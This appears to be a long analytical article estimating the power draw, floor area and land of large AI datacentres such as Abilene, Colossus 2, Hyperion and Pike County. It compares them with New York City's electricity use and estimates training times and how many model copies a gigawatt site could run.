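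When a site's chips haven't been disclosed, Epoch AI estimates its computing power demand from its cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling capacity can't be much lower than the power its computers draw. Most large AI sites keep this equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the cooling units, count and measure their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. For example, a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. This method put the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

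Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same comparisons, so it is probably somewhat less accurate on a new site. Product specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Epoch AI's general error margin, a factor of 1.4, allows for some of this uncertainty.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

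Of the power figures for the three leading sites, Abilene's is the firmest. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with a total of 618 MW, or an average of 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the last two to 1 November by comparing satellite photographs of them with earlier photographs of buildings that are now running. Oracle gave no date for those two, so Abilene may have had only 618 MW when the ranking put it at 824 MW.

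New Carlisle's power figure is the weakest of the three. Amazon cools its standard buildings with outside air and without visible chillers, so the cooling model doesn't apply, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead works from permits, chip efficiency and the dates when roofs were finished. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the site was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips. At 0.8 kW per chip, that is about 400 MW, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that seven buildings and 398 MW were operating.

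Cleanview, which tracks American datacentre projects, also puts Colossus 2 and New Carlisle at the top, but it ranks a campus owned by QTS in Richmond, Virginia, third, with 921 MW in 16 buildings. QTS rents the space out, mainly to Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI concentrates on sites with specialised AI chips that opened in 2024 or later, which may be why Richmond isn't near the top of its list.

### From the computers to the power line

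Epoch AI calculates a site's facility power by multiplying its IT power by a peak PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power when the site is at its highest load. For New Carlisle, the default peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 1,240 MW.

Epoch AI used substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and company reports to make six estimates of the facility power of one Abilene building. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings would draw 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that the developer planned. Dividing 147 MW by the building's 103 MW of IT power gives a peak PUE of 1.43. Abilene's chillers use refrigeration and release heat into hot Texas air, which takes more electricity than cooling by evaporating water.

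Colossus 2 also cools with air, and the default of 1.4 gives it a facility power of 1,320 MW for the November figure and about 1,740 MW for the later one. It therefore probably had more facility power than New Carlisle even when it ranked second.

New Carlisle's 1,240 MW capacity is 22% of New York City's average demand, but this compares the site's maximum draw with the city's average. Epoch AI says these sites typically consume 60–80% of capacity on average, because chips are sometimes idle or need maintenance. New Carlisle would then average 750 to 1,000 MW, or 13–18% of the city's average demand. Colossus 2, at its later, larger size, would average 18–25%. Its full capacity at that size is about 17% of the city's summer peak.

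No single site uses nearly as much electricity as New York City, but AI datacentres together passed the city some time ago. The 99 sites on the later list have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW. At 60–80% use they would average 12 to 16 GW, more than twice the city's average. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing power.

Site capacity also gives a better figure for the electricity each chip needs. Epoch AI rates chips by 8-bit operations, which use a coarser number format than 16-bit ones. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 of them a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch's total of 2 × 10^21 operations a second for Abilene is therefore one million H100-equivalents, which need about 1.15 kW each with cooling. Dividing by the 16-bit speed would wrongly give two million, at 0.6 kW each. Colossus 2 needs 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent and New Carlisle 1.5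 kW.

Those figures are higher than the 0.7 kW calculated from the power of a Blackwell rack, partly because a site must be able to supply every server at maximum power as well as the storage and networks. At 60–80% average use, Abilene would draw 0.7 to 0.9 kW per H100-equivalent, so the rack figure is reasonable for estimating electricity consumption. A figure of 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent overstates the capacity a new Nvidia site needs by only about a fifth.

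### Floor area and density

Floor areas are harder to find than power figures, and the available ones come from trade publications and trackers, not permits. gentic.news gives about four million square feet for Abilene's eight buildings. DataCenterNews reports that each building at New Carlisle exceeds 200,000 square feet, so the 18 that were running in November together cover more than 3.6 million.

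Colossus 2 began in a Memphis warehouse, which Cleanview lists at one million square feet, and has since expanded into a second building across the state line in Mississippi. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, gives 2.6 million square feet for three buildings, including the older Colossus 1, a former Electrolux factory of about 785,000 square feet. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves about 1.8 million square feet for the two buildings of Colossus 2.

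The table uses the November power figures, because these floor areas go with them.

| Site | IT power | Facility power | Gross floor area | Watts per sq ft | Site area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | at least 3.6 million sq ft | up to 345 | 1,200 acres |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | 1.8 million sq ft | 730 | 100 acres (Memphis building) |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,180 MW | 4 million sq ft | 295 | 875 acres |

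Any of these floor areas could easily be off by a quarter. Even so, all three sites use far more than 100 watts per square foot, a round figure that better suits an ordinary datacentre. Floor areas calculated at 100 watts per square foot are three to seven times too large for a machine housed in a building like these. A one-megawatt system, such as Cannell's for a thousand agents, would need about 3,400 square feet at Abilene's density instead of 10,000.

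Abilene's capacity per square foot is about a hundred times the Empire State Building's 3 watts, and its average draw per square foot is 60 to 80 times that figure.

Most of the floor in an AI datacentre has no computer on it. By Epoch AI's count, Abilene has about 403,000 Blackwell chips, which would fill 5,600 racks of 72. At half a square metre each, the racks cover about 30,000 square feet, less than 1% of the floor. Aisles, pumps, pipes, electrical gear, batteries and offices take up much of the rest. A designer short of room could pack these more tightly. Colossus 2 has more chips than Abilene in less than half the space.

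Site area varies much more than floor area. Epoch AI puts Abilene at 875 acres, while gentic.news puts it at 1,000. New Carlisle's 1,200 acres include land for 14 buildings that Amazon has not yet built. Colossus 2 covers only 100 acres, partly because the gas turbines that power it are on separate land in Mississippi. A datacentre that drew as much power as New York City does on average, and used as much land per megawatt as Abilene, would need about 4,200 acres, or 29% of Manhattan's area.

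### An Empire State Building full of AI chips

The popular claim pairs the floor space of the Empire State Building with the electricity demand of New York City, but at real power densities the two are far apart. At Abilene's 295 watts per square foot, a datacentre filling the building would need about 790 MW, or 14% of the city's average demand. Matching that demand would take seven such buildings, or 21 at 100 watts per square foot.

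At New Carlisle's density the tower would draw up to 930 MW. At Colossus 2's it would draw about 2 GW, so three towers would come close to the city's average demand. Future racks may be denser still, and someone could probably design a datacentre that fitted both parts of the claim, though the building would be very unusual.

Removing the heat would be the hard part. In September 2025 Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 MW of computing, or about 1.65 MW each. The tower at Abilene's density would have some 560 MW of computing and need about 340 chillers. A chiller of that size is roughly 40 feet long and 8 feet wide, so 340 would cover 109,000 square feet with no gaps between them, more than the Empire State Building's entire plot of about 84,000 square feet. Evaporative cooling towers would take less room but use a great deal of water.

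Electricity and floor space must therefore be considered separately. A tower at Abilene's density would hold about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Whether that is more or less than human-level AI would require depends on how the owner uses them, and training is the most demanding single use.

### How long a training run takes

The time a run takes depends on four numbers:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

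Grok 4 is the largest training run on *Power & grid demand*, a page that reproduces Epoch AI's list of notable models. Its total is estimated at 10^26.7, or about 5 × 10^26, FLOP, as xAI hasn't published the figure. Epoch AI put the cluster at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip can do 10^15 FLOP/s and averages 40% of that speed (its utilisation), the cluster does 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days.

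That time could easily be shorter or longer. If xAI trained in 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI thinks most leading developers now do, each chip could run up to twice as fast and the time would fall to about 72 days. At 30% utilisation, the 16-bit run would take 193 days. The estimate of total FLOP could also be wrong by a good deal more than the chip speed or utilisation.

At 1.4 kW per H100, Grok 4's cluster would have drawn about 140 MW. *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data, agrees with this, since its largest run had passed 100 MW by August 2026. Drawing 140 MW for 145 days would use about 490 GWh, which is what New York City uses in three and a half days.

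Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82, to account for the rest of the servers, and then by the PUE. By this method, GPT-4's 25,000 A100 chips, at 400 W each, would have drawn 18 MW in servers and 22 MW with a PUE of 1.2. The 30 MW sometimes reported for GPT-4 is high but plausible, since a less efficient building would add several megawatts. Grok 4's run therefore drew five or six times as much power as GPT-4's. It did about 25 times as much computation, if the usual estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, because the chips had improved and the run was probably longer.

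The same formula shows what the three sites could do if their owners gave every chip to one run, at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation. The last column is for a run 25 times the size of Grok 4's. Training runs would reach that size after two more years of growth at 5× a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier models.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Grok 4's run | A run 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
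| Grok 4's own cluster | 100,000 | 145 days | 10 years |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 18 days | 440 days |
| Abilene | 1,019,000 | 14 days | 355 days |
| Colossus 2, later figure | 1,475,000 | 10 days | 245 days |

Abilene could repeat GPT-4's training in about 14 hours. It would need most of a year for the larger run, and developers rarely want to wait that long, because rivals' models and their own methods improve in the meantime.

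Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a human-level model, but the table can be used to estimate the size of the site for any assumed total. On the same assumptions, a run that must finish in 100 days needs one H100-equivalent for every 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A total of 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's, would take 290,000 H100-equivalents. At Abilene's power and floor space per H100-equivalent, they would need about 330 MW and 1.1 million square feet, two-fifths of the floor space of the Empire State Building. A total of 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP would take 3.6 million H100-equivalents, about 4.2 GW and 14 million square feet. That is three-quarters of New York City's average electricity demand and the floor space of more than five Empire State Buildings. Allowing a year instead of 100 days would reduce this larger site to roughly the size of Abilene.

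A new model doesn't always use a larger training run than the last, however. The same list puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the figure for the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI got a better model from much less training computation, and anyone who extends the trend line to human-level AI is assuming that such savings won't be the main influence on how much computation training takes.

### One site, many jobs

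The table above assumes that a whole site works on one training run, which seldom happens. Epoch AI warns that a datacentre can run many jobs in parallel and divide its chips among customers. Colossus 2 already has three users. Grok 4's 140 MW would be about a tenth of what Colossus 2 could draw in November. The rest of such a site can run finished models, test ideas for the next model or train several smaller ones.

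Several campuses can share one training run if fast enough links connect them, so the largest site doesn't set a firm limit on the largest run. Epoch AI calls this uncommon and says developers have demonstrated it only on runs below the largest scale. Splitting a run would let a company use spare power in several places, but it adds points of failure. Epoch AI expected most training to stay on one site as long as sites grow quickly enough.

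### How fast the largest site grows

Epoch AI finds that the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months. In August 2024 the largest was a Google campus at Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW. Colossus 1 reached 278 MW in February 2025, New Carlisle 398 MW in June 2025, and Colossus 2 about 950 MW in the summer of 2026.

The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 1.1 million in mid-2026. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year. Better chips must therefore have raised the computing power per watt at the record sites by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate for AI hardware in general. Colossus 1, with older chips, had 1.4 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent in February 2025, and Colossus 2 had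 0.85 kW about sixteen months later.

Both rates are based on a short record. The trend in computing power has only ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them at random to allow for errors in size and date, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

Construction has also run late. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later dates were March, June and November respectively. Delays of two to four months are very good by the standards of large building projects. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months, helped by an existing warehouse, while New Carlisle took a little over two years to reach a similar size and Abilene almost two and a half.

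The IT power of the largest site may not keep doubling every ten months. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the doubling continued from 946 MW in June 2026, the largest site would have about 4.7 GW by the spring of 2028. Epoch AI's November ranking projected that the largest site at that date would be Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with less than half as much.

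## Planned multi-gigawatt sites: Hyperion, Pike County and the New York City comparison

Companies have announced datacentres several times larger than any now running, and most comparisons with New York City come from those announcements. An announced figure may leave out cooling, and it may describe either a building under construction or one the company hopes to have in the 2030s. People quote both kinds of figure for Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana.

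### Hyperion: 5 GW or 1.6 GW

Meta broke ground on its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024. In July 2026 it raised the planned capacity from a little over 2 GW to 5 GW, according to CNA's *Meta expands Louisiana data center to 5 gigawatts, investment crosses $50 billion*. Louisiana Economic Development's announcement, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, specifies 5 GW of IT capacity on a campus of nearly 10 million square feet.

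None of Hyperion is running yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the first phase will open at the start of 2028 with 1,632 MW of IT power. Satellite photographs from April 2026 showed finished roofs on two buildings and work in progress on others. The grid operator is preparing for a load of 1.8 GW, about a third of New York City's average demand. Epoch AI found "no concrete evidence" that this site alone would reach 5 GW.

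The two figures apply to different dates, so they don't contradict each other. KPEL's *Meta's Richland Parish Data Center Is Now a $50 Billion Project* reports that Meta expects both phases to be fully operational by 2036.

The power stations suggest that Meta is serious about the larger figure. Lake (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* that Entergy, the local utility, is building ten gas plants and 240 miles of transmission lines at Meta's expense. At a PUE of 1.2, 5 GW of computing needs 6 GW of electricity in total. KPEL reports 4.5 GW of new generating capacity, which would be too little, but The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports more than 7 GW. The Next Web's figure is more likely, since the first three plants account for 2,262 MW and ten of that size would generate 7.5 GW. Entergy applied to the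 state regulator in March 2026 to build the other seven.

The price is a reason for caution about the 5 GW plan. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase will cost $61.8 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, 5 GW would cost about $190 billion, close to The Next Web's figure of $200 billion and nearly four times the $50 billion Meta has committed. The $50 billion probably leaves out most of the chips, which Meta could buy later or not at all.

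### The size of Manhattan

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that one of the company's planned sites "covers a significant part of the footprint of Manhattan", TechCentral reported. According to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, Donald Trump told his cabinet that the campus was the size of Manhattan and showed them a graphic from Zuckerberg with the campus laid over a map of the island. Trump told the story of the map again at Davos in January 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune.

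Manhattan has a land area of about 59 square kilometres. Published figures for Hyperion's land differ, partly because Meta kept buying more. Fortune (2026) found that Meta had added about 1,400 acres to the original 2,250.

| Source | Acres | Square kilometres | Share of Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, traced from satellite images | 2,700 | 11 | 19% |
| Cleanview and KPEL | 3,200 | 13 | 22% |
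| Fortune, both purchases | 3,650 | 15 | 25% |
| The Next Web | nearly 4,000 | 16 | 27% |

Zuckerberg's wording is fair, if a fifth to a quarter counts as a significant part. Trump's version is four or five times too large.

Both men were talking about land, most of which will have no building on it. The 10 million square feet must be floor area, because the site is about 15 times larger. That is 3.7 times the floor area of the Empire State Building, and on a single storey it would cover 1.6% of Manhattan. Similarly, Epoch AI found that the eight main buildings at Abilene cover about a tenth of the campus.

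If Meta fits 5 GW of computing into that space, the power density will be about 600 watts per square foot, twice Abilene's but below Colossus 2's. At that density, a site drawing as much power as New York City does on average would need the floor space of three and a half Empire State Buildings.

### Pike County: up to 8 GW

The largest of these plans is for Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a plant that enriched uranium from 1954 until 2001. In March 2026 the US government announced a 10 GW datacentre there, starting with 800 MW (Donaldson, 2026, *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio*). The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

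Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio* describes the more detailed August plan, which starts with 4.25 GW of IT power and gives Nvidia an option to add 3.75 GW, for a total of 8 GW. OpenAI will use the site, which will open in phases from 2028. The 10 GW announced in March may be the same plan with cooling included, since 8 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25 is 10 GW.

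A federal official told Ohio television that the site would grow to about 8 GW over five years, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) gives six years for construction.

In late 2026, the county and SB Energy had also not yet reached a definitive agreement on the local terms. A draft dated 18 November, which Pike County (2026) published for comment, allows for up to 17 datacentre buildings on several thousand acres. It sets annual payments for each building that SB Energy completes, so the county has allowed for fewer being built. Epoch AI, which tracks a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, left Pike County out of its November list of the five largest planned sites.

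If 17 buildings held the full 8 GW, each would have 470 MW of IT power, more than four times as much as an Abilene building. No floor area has been published. The campus would need about 16 million square feet at Hyperion's planned density, equal to the floor area of six Empire State Buildings, and twice that at Abilene's density.

### Fairwater Wisconsin: about 2.3 GW

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is the only one of the three already operating. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that it had finished the first datacentre there, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts it at 369 MW of IT power. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives a similar 337.6 MW, in 1.2 million square feet.

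Epoch AI projects 737 MW in February 2027, when a second building opens, and 2,263 MW in May 2028, when nine more do. It assumed that all the new buildings would take two years from May 2026. That schedule now looks optimistic. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reported in October that the second datacentre was due in 2028 and that Microsoft had redrawn the expansion as seven larger buildings. A company statement implied that none of the seven had started going up.

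The redrawn expansion has 5.8 million square feet of floor, up from 5.2 million. With the first datacentre and a second of the same size, the total is about 8.2 million square feet, or the floor area of three Empire State Buildings. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) lists an original 315 acres of land, approvals for another 1,000 and a 160-acre purchase, which together equal about a tenth of Manhattan.

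The table compares the average power each site would use if fully built as planned with New York City's 5.7 GW. The estimates include cooling, at a PUE of 1.2, and assume the usual average use of 60–80% of capacity.

| Site | IT power running, late 2026 | Full plan, IT power | Full plan with cooling | Likely average draw | Share of the city's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | 0 | 5 GW by 2036 | 6.0 GW | 3.6–4.8 GW | 63–84% |
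| Pike County | 0 | 8 GW by 2031 or 2032 | 9.6 GW | 5.8–7.7 GW | 101–135% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.37 GW | 2.3 GW by 2028 | 2.7 GW | 1.6–2.2 GW | 29–38% |

Only Pike County would use more electricity than New York City over a year, and only if Nvidia takes up its option and SB Energy builds everything. Its maximum draw would then be close to the city's summer peak.

### Comparisons with New York and San Diego

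The New York comparisons began before any of these plans. In September 2024 OpenAI was seeking the US government's help to build datacentres of 5 GW each, according to Bloomberg and New York Times reports summarised in Meyer (2024), *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*. Each would hold two million chips, or 2.5 kW per chip. That is realistic, since Abilene has 2.9 kW of capacity per chip.

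Joe Dominguez, who runs the nuclear power company Constellation Energy, had heard that Sam Altman wanted five to seven of these 5 GW sites. Alex de Vries, who studies the energy use of technology, calculated that seven would use twice as much power as New York State. Seven sites would draw 35 GW at full power, and the state uses roughly 150,000 GWh a year, or 17 GW on average, so the comparison holds if all seven run at full power all year. At 60–80% of capacity, they would use 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as the state. Even at full power, they would draw only 1.2 times the state's 2024 summer peak.

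Dominguez told Bloomberg that a 5 GW site wasn't feasible, and certainly not on the timescale OpenAI had in mind. Two years later, the largest site has about a quarter of that capacity.

Bye's comparison of one 5 GW site to New York City's average demand is nearly right, but only if the site runs at full power day and night. The Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026) compared Hyperion's 5 GW to the city's use on a winter day, which is also reasonable because the city uses less electricity in winter than in summer. But the 5 GW excludes cooling, and Meta doesn't expect to reach it for another decade.

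The best-known comparison came in September 2025, when *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025) equated OpenAI's planned 17 GW with the combined demand of New York City and San Diego. The article used peak demand for both cities, 10 GW for New York in summer and just over 5 GW for San Diego in the 2024 heat wave. These add up to just over 15 GW, a little less than the 17 GW planned.

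The 5 GW figure for San Diego is over six times Epoch AI's 800 MW. Part of the gap comes from comparing a record peak with an annual average, but a city's peak is rarely more than two or three times its average. The two figures probably also cover different areas. San Diego has about 1.4 million people, so 5 GW would be 3.6 kW per person, three times New York's figure at its own peak. But the local utility serves about 3.7 million people across San Diego County and part of Orange County, which brings 5 GW down to about 1.4 kW per person, a believable level for a heat wave. The 5 GW therefore almost certainly covers the whole region, and the 800 MW only the city.

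New York City and San Diego together use 6.5 GW on average, and 17 GW of datacentre capacity is 2.6 times that. Datacentres running at 60–80% of that capacity would still use 1.6 to 2.1 times as much electricity in a year as the two cities. Fortune's headline therefore understated their energy use, although it was about right for peak demand.

The New York City comparison was misleading about the size of a single datacentre. Roytburg valued each OpenAI site at about $50 billion and all of them at $850 billion, which implies 17 sites averaging 1 GW. Each would draw less than a fifth of the city's average demand.

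Forecasts can also change after publication. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for the Wisconsin site by late 2027, against an average of 2.4 GW for Los Angeles. The current projection, including cooling, is 2.7 GW in 2028. At full capacity the site would still use more power than the city does on average, but its average use would probably be lower than the city's.

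### Why human-level AI might need such sites

These comparisons don't show how capable the AI will be. The argument linking large sites to human-level AI is that models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and no model yet matches a skilled person across most fields. If more computation keeps producing more capable models, a human-level model will need much more of it than today's models, and today's sites would take too long to supply it.

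Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote when he announced Fairwater, "If intelligence is the log of compute… it starts with a lot of compute!" (post reproduced by Windows Central). Under that relationship, intelligence rises by the same amount each time computation grows tenfold, so each equal step takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

Bye cites a forecast of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run at the end of the decade, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. The increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about 25-fold. The table shows how long the 2030 run would take on different machines, again at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

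| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, latest figure | 1.5 million | 10.7 years |
| Hyperion, first phase, 2028 | 4.1 million | 3.8 years |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 2028 | 4.5 million | 3.5 years |
| Cluster forecast for 2030 | 20 million | 290 days |

If human-level AI needs 2 × 10^29 FLOP, even the sites due in 2028 are too small, because developers rarely want to wait even one year for a training run. But that figure comes from extending a trend in what companies spend on training. It could be 100 times more than human-level AI needs, or too little.

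### How much power a training run might use in 2030

Bye cites Epoch AI's forecast of 6 GW for the largest runs of 2030 and a forecast of about 5 GW from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Both figures are close to New York City's average electricity demand.

A simple extrapolation from Grok 4's cluster, which drew about 140 MW in 2025, gives a wider range of 4.5 to 14 GW for the largest run in 2030. The low end assumes that power doubles every year, and the high end assumes that it grows 2.5-fold a year. The largest site's power has been growing 2.3-fold a year, between these two rates.

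The power estimate depends as much on chip efficiency as on the trend. Epoch AI's 6 GW estimate assumes 0.3 kW per H100-equivalent. Hyperion's first phase works out at 0.39 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, or 0.47 kW with cooling, and at 0.47 kW the same run would need 9.5 GW. Efficiency has been improving by about 40% a year, so chips installed a year or two after Hyperion's could reach 0.3 kW.

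Pike County's full 8 GW of IT power would run about 20 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion's efficiency. Pike County is the only announced site in this section that could host the forecast run by itself. The full site won't be complete by 2030, but its first 4.25 GW might be.

Bye thought America might have one 5 GW site by 2030 but was highly unlikely to have more than three. She saw power supply as the main obstacle. Transmission lines typically take about ten years to build. The West County Energy Center in Florida, a 3.6 GW gas plant, took five years from permit to completion, and only one other American gas plant of similar size had been built in 25 years. Pike County's gas generation would be 9.2 GW, two and a half times as large, on a similar timetable.

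### Cheaper training, several sites and other uses

Better algorithms could make the larger sites unnecessary. If human-level AI would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP with present methods, and better methods cut that to a third each year, it would take 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP after three years, which Abilene could do in about 210 days. GPT-5 is an example of better methods saving compute.

Companies usually use those savings to train a better model instead of building a smaller site, so more efficient training hasn't slowed construction. They do this because they are competing, but human-level ability is a fixed target, and each improvement in method lowers the computation needed to reach it, whatever companies build.

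Training could also be spread over several sites. Each site can train its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites then periodically combine their weight changes. For a model with a trillion weights, sending one byte per weight means moving a terabyte, which would take under a second on a link carrying 10 terabits a second. Such links are expensive over long distances, but according to Windows Central, Microsoft intends to connect its Fairwater sites into what amounts to one supercomputer.

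Five sites the size of Hyperion's first phase would together have the 20 million H100-equivalents forecast for 2030. Epoch AI expects two other sites, Google's Goodnight and QTS Cedar Rapids, to have at least two million each by the end of 2027. Spreading the run across several sites wouldn't save electricity, but no single datacentre would need as much power as New York City.

The argument's weakest assumption is that companies are building these sites mainly to train one model. Altman defended OpenAI's 17 GW by saying that ChatGPT use had grown tenfold in 18 months. Grok 4's training run drew 140 MW, less than 1% of the 20.4 GW of facility power at the AI sites Epoch AI now tracks. Newer runs may be several times larger and still leave most of that capacity for other work.

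Some of the datacentre capacity in the headlines isn't for AI chips. Microsoft plans to have about 38 GW of datacentres by 2032, up from 12 GW now, according to CNA's *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032*, which relays a Bloomberg report. About 2 GW of the current total is for specialised AI chips, and that should rise to 13 GW, about a third of the total, by 2032.

Training does matter at some sites. Louisiana's announcement says Hyperion will house Meta's largest training cluster, and Epoch AI thinks Fairwater is probably used to train models for OpenAI. None of the companies has published how it will divide a site between training and other work. But if ChatGPT use keeps growing, OpenAI will need much of its planned 17 GW even if its next model is no more capable than the last.

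## A one-gigawatt site filled with human-level workers

If a company uses most of a site's chips to run finished models, the site's size determines how many copies can work at once:

copies = (facility power ÷ power per H100) × 10^15 FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ FLOP/s per copy

At 1.4 kW per H100, one gigawatt runs about 700,000 H100s, which do 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at full speed, but chips running a model rarely get near full speed. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, assumes a utilisation of 5% to 30%. The table uses the range of figures for the brain's computation, and its third column assumes 20% utilisation.

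| FLOP/s per copy | Copies at full speed | Copies at 20% utilisation | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 70 million | 14 million | 59 million |
| 10^15 | 700,000 | 140,000 | 590,000 |
| 10^17 | 7,000 | 1,400 | 5,900 |

The last column multiplies the third by 4.2, because a copy can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40. This assumes that each copy works at a person's speed. Running the copies twice as fast would take twice the FLOP/s for each, so the site would hold half as many and produce the same amount of work.

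Newer chips would raise the figure in every row. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a gigawatt would run 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 870,000 at Abilene's 1.15 kW each. This roughly twofold difference matters little because the rows differ by a factor of 10,000.

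### The same site with a real model

The power that real models use narrows the range a good deal. Dividing one gigawatt by the watts per agent from the Kimi K3 tests gives these populations:

| Model and hardware | Power per copy | Copies on 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on Vera Rubin | 120 W | 8.3 million |
| Kimi K3 on GB300, larger batches | about 200 W | 5 million |
| Kimi K3 on GB300, as measured | 1.5 kW | 670,000 |
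| A model 100 times the size of Mistral Large 4 | 12 kW | 83,000 |

On the newest racks, the site could run about one agent for every resident of New York City, while using a little over a sixth as much electricity as the city does on average. At the 60–80% of capacity that large sites typically use, it would run 5 to 6.6 million agents.

Epoch AI converts the number of agents into a number of workers in two ways. One compares an agent's output with the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI takes to be 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, as many as 18 people think in a working day. On that basis, the site's 8.3 million agents would equal 150 million workers.

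The other conversion uses tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can finish. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million. One agent would do the work of between half a person and five people, and the site would equal 4.5 to 45 million workers. This conversion is better because it counts finished work. But it is based on tests of a 2025 model on software tasks, and it applies only to jobs the model can do.

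### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

A company that has just trained a model already owns enough chips to run many copies of it. During training, the chips calculate the model's output for each token and then work backwards to adjust the weights. Together, these steps take about three times as much computation as the first alone. The same chips could therefore run the finished model on about three tokens in the time they take to train on one.

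Llama 3.1 405B shows how this adds up. Training on one token took about 6 FLOP per parameter, or 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP covered about 16 trillion tokens. Over 72 days that is 2.6 million tokens a second. The same 16,000 chips could in principle run the finished model at 7.9 million tokens a second, enough for 160,000 copies at 50 tokens each. In general:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

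The model's size cancels out of the formula because a larger model takes more computation per token both to train and to run. The result depends on how much text the chips processed.

Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but the formula assumes the two are equally efficient. At the long-document test's 390 W per copy, Llama's 22 MW would run about 56,000 copies, a third of the number above. But developers own far more chips than one training run uses. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on computing for research and development. Running models for customers takes still more chips, about 44% of OpenAI's total in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

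### Published estimates

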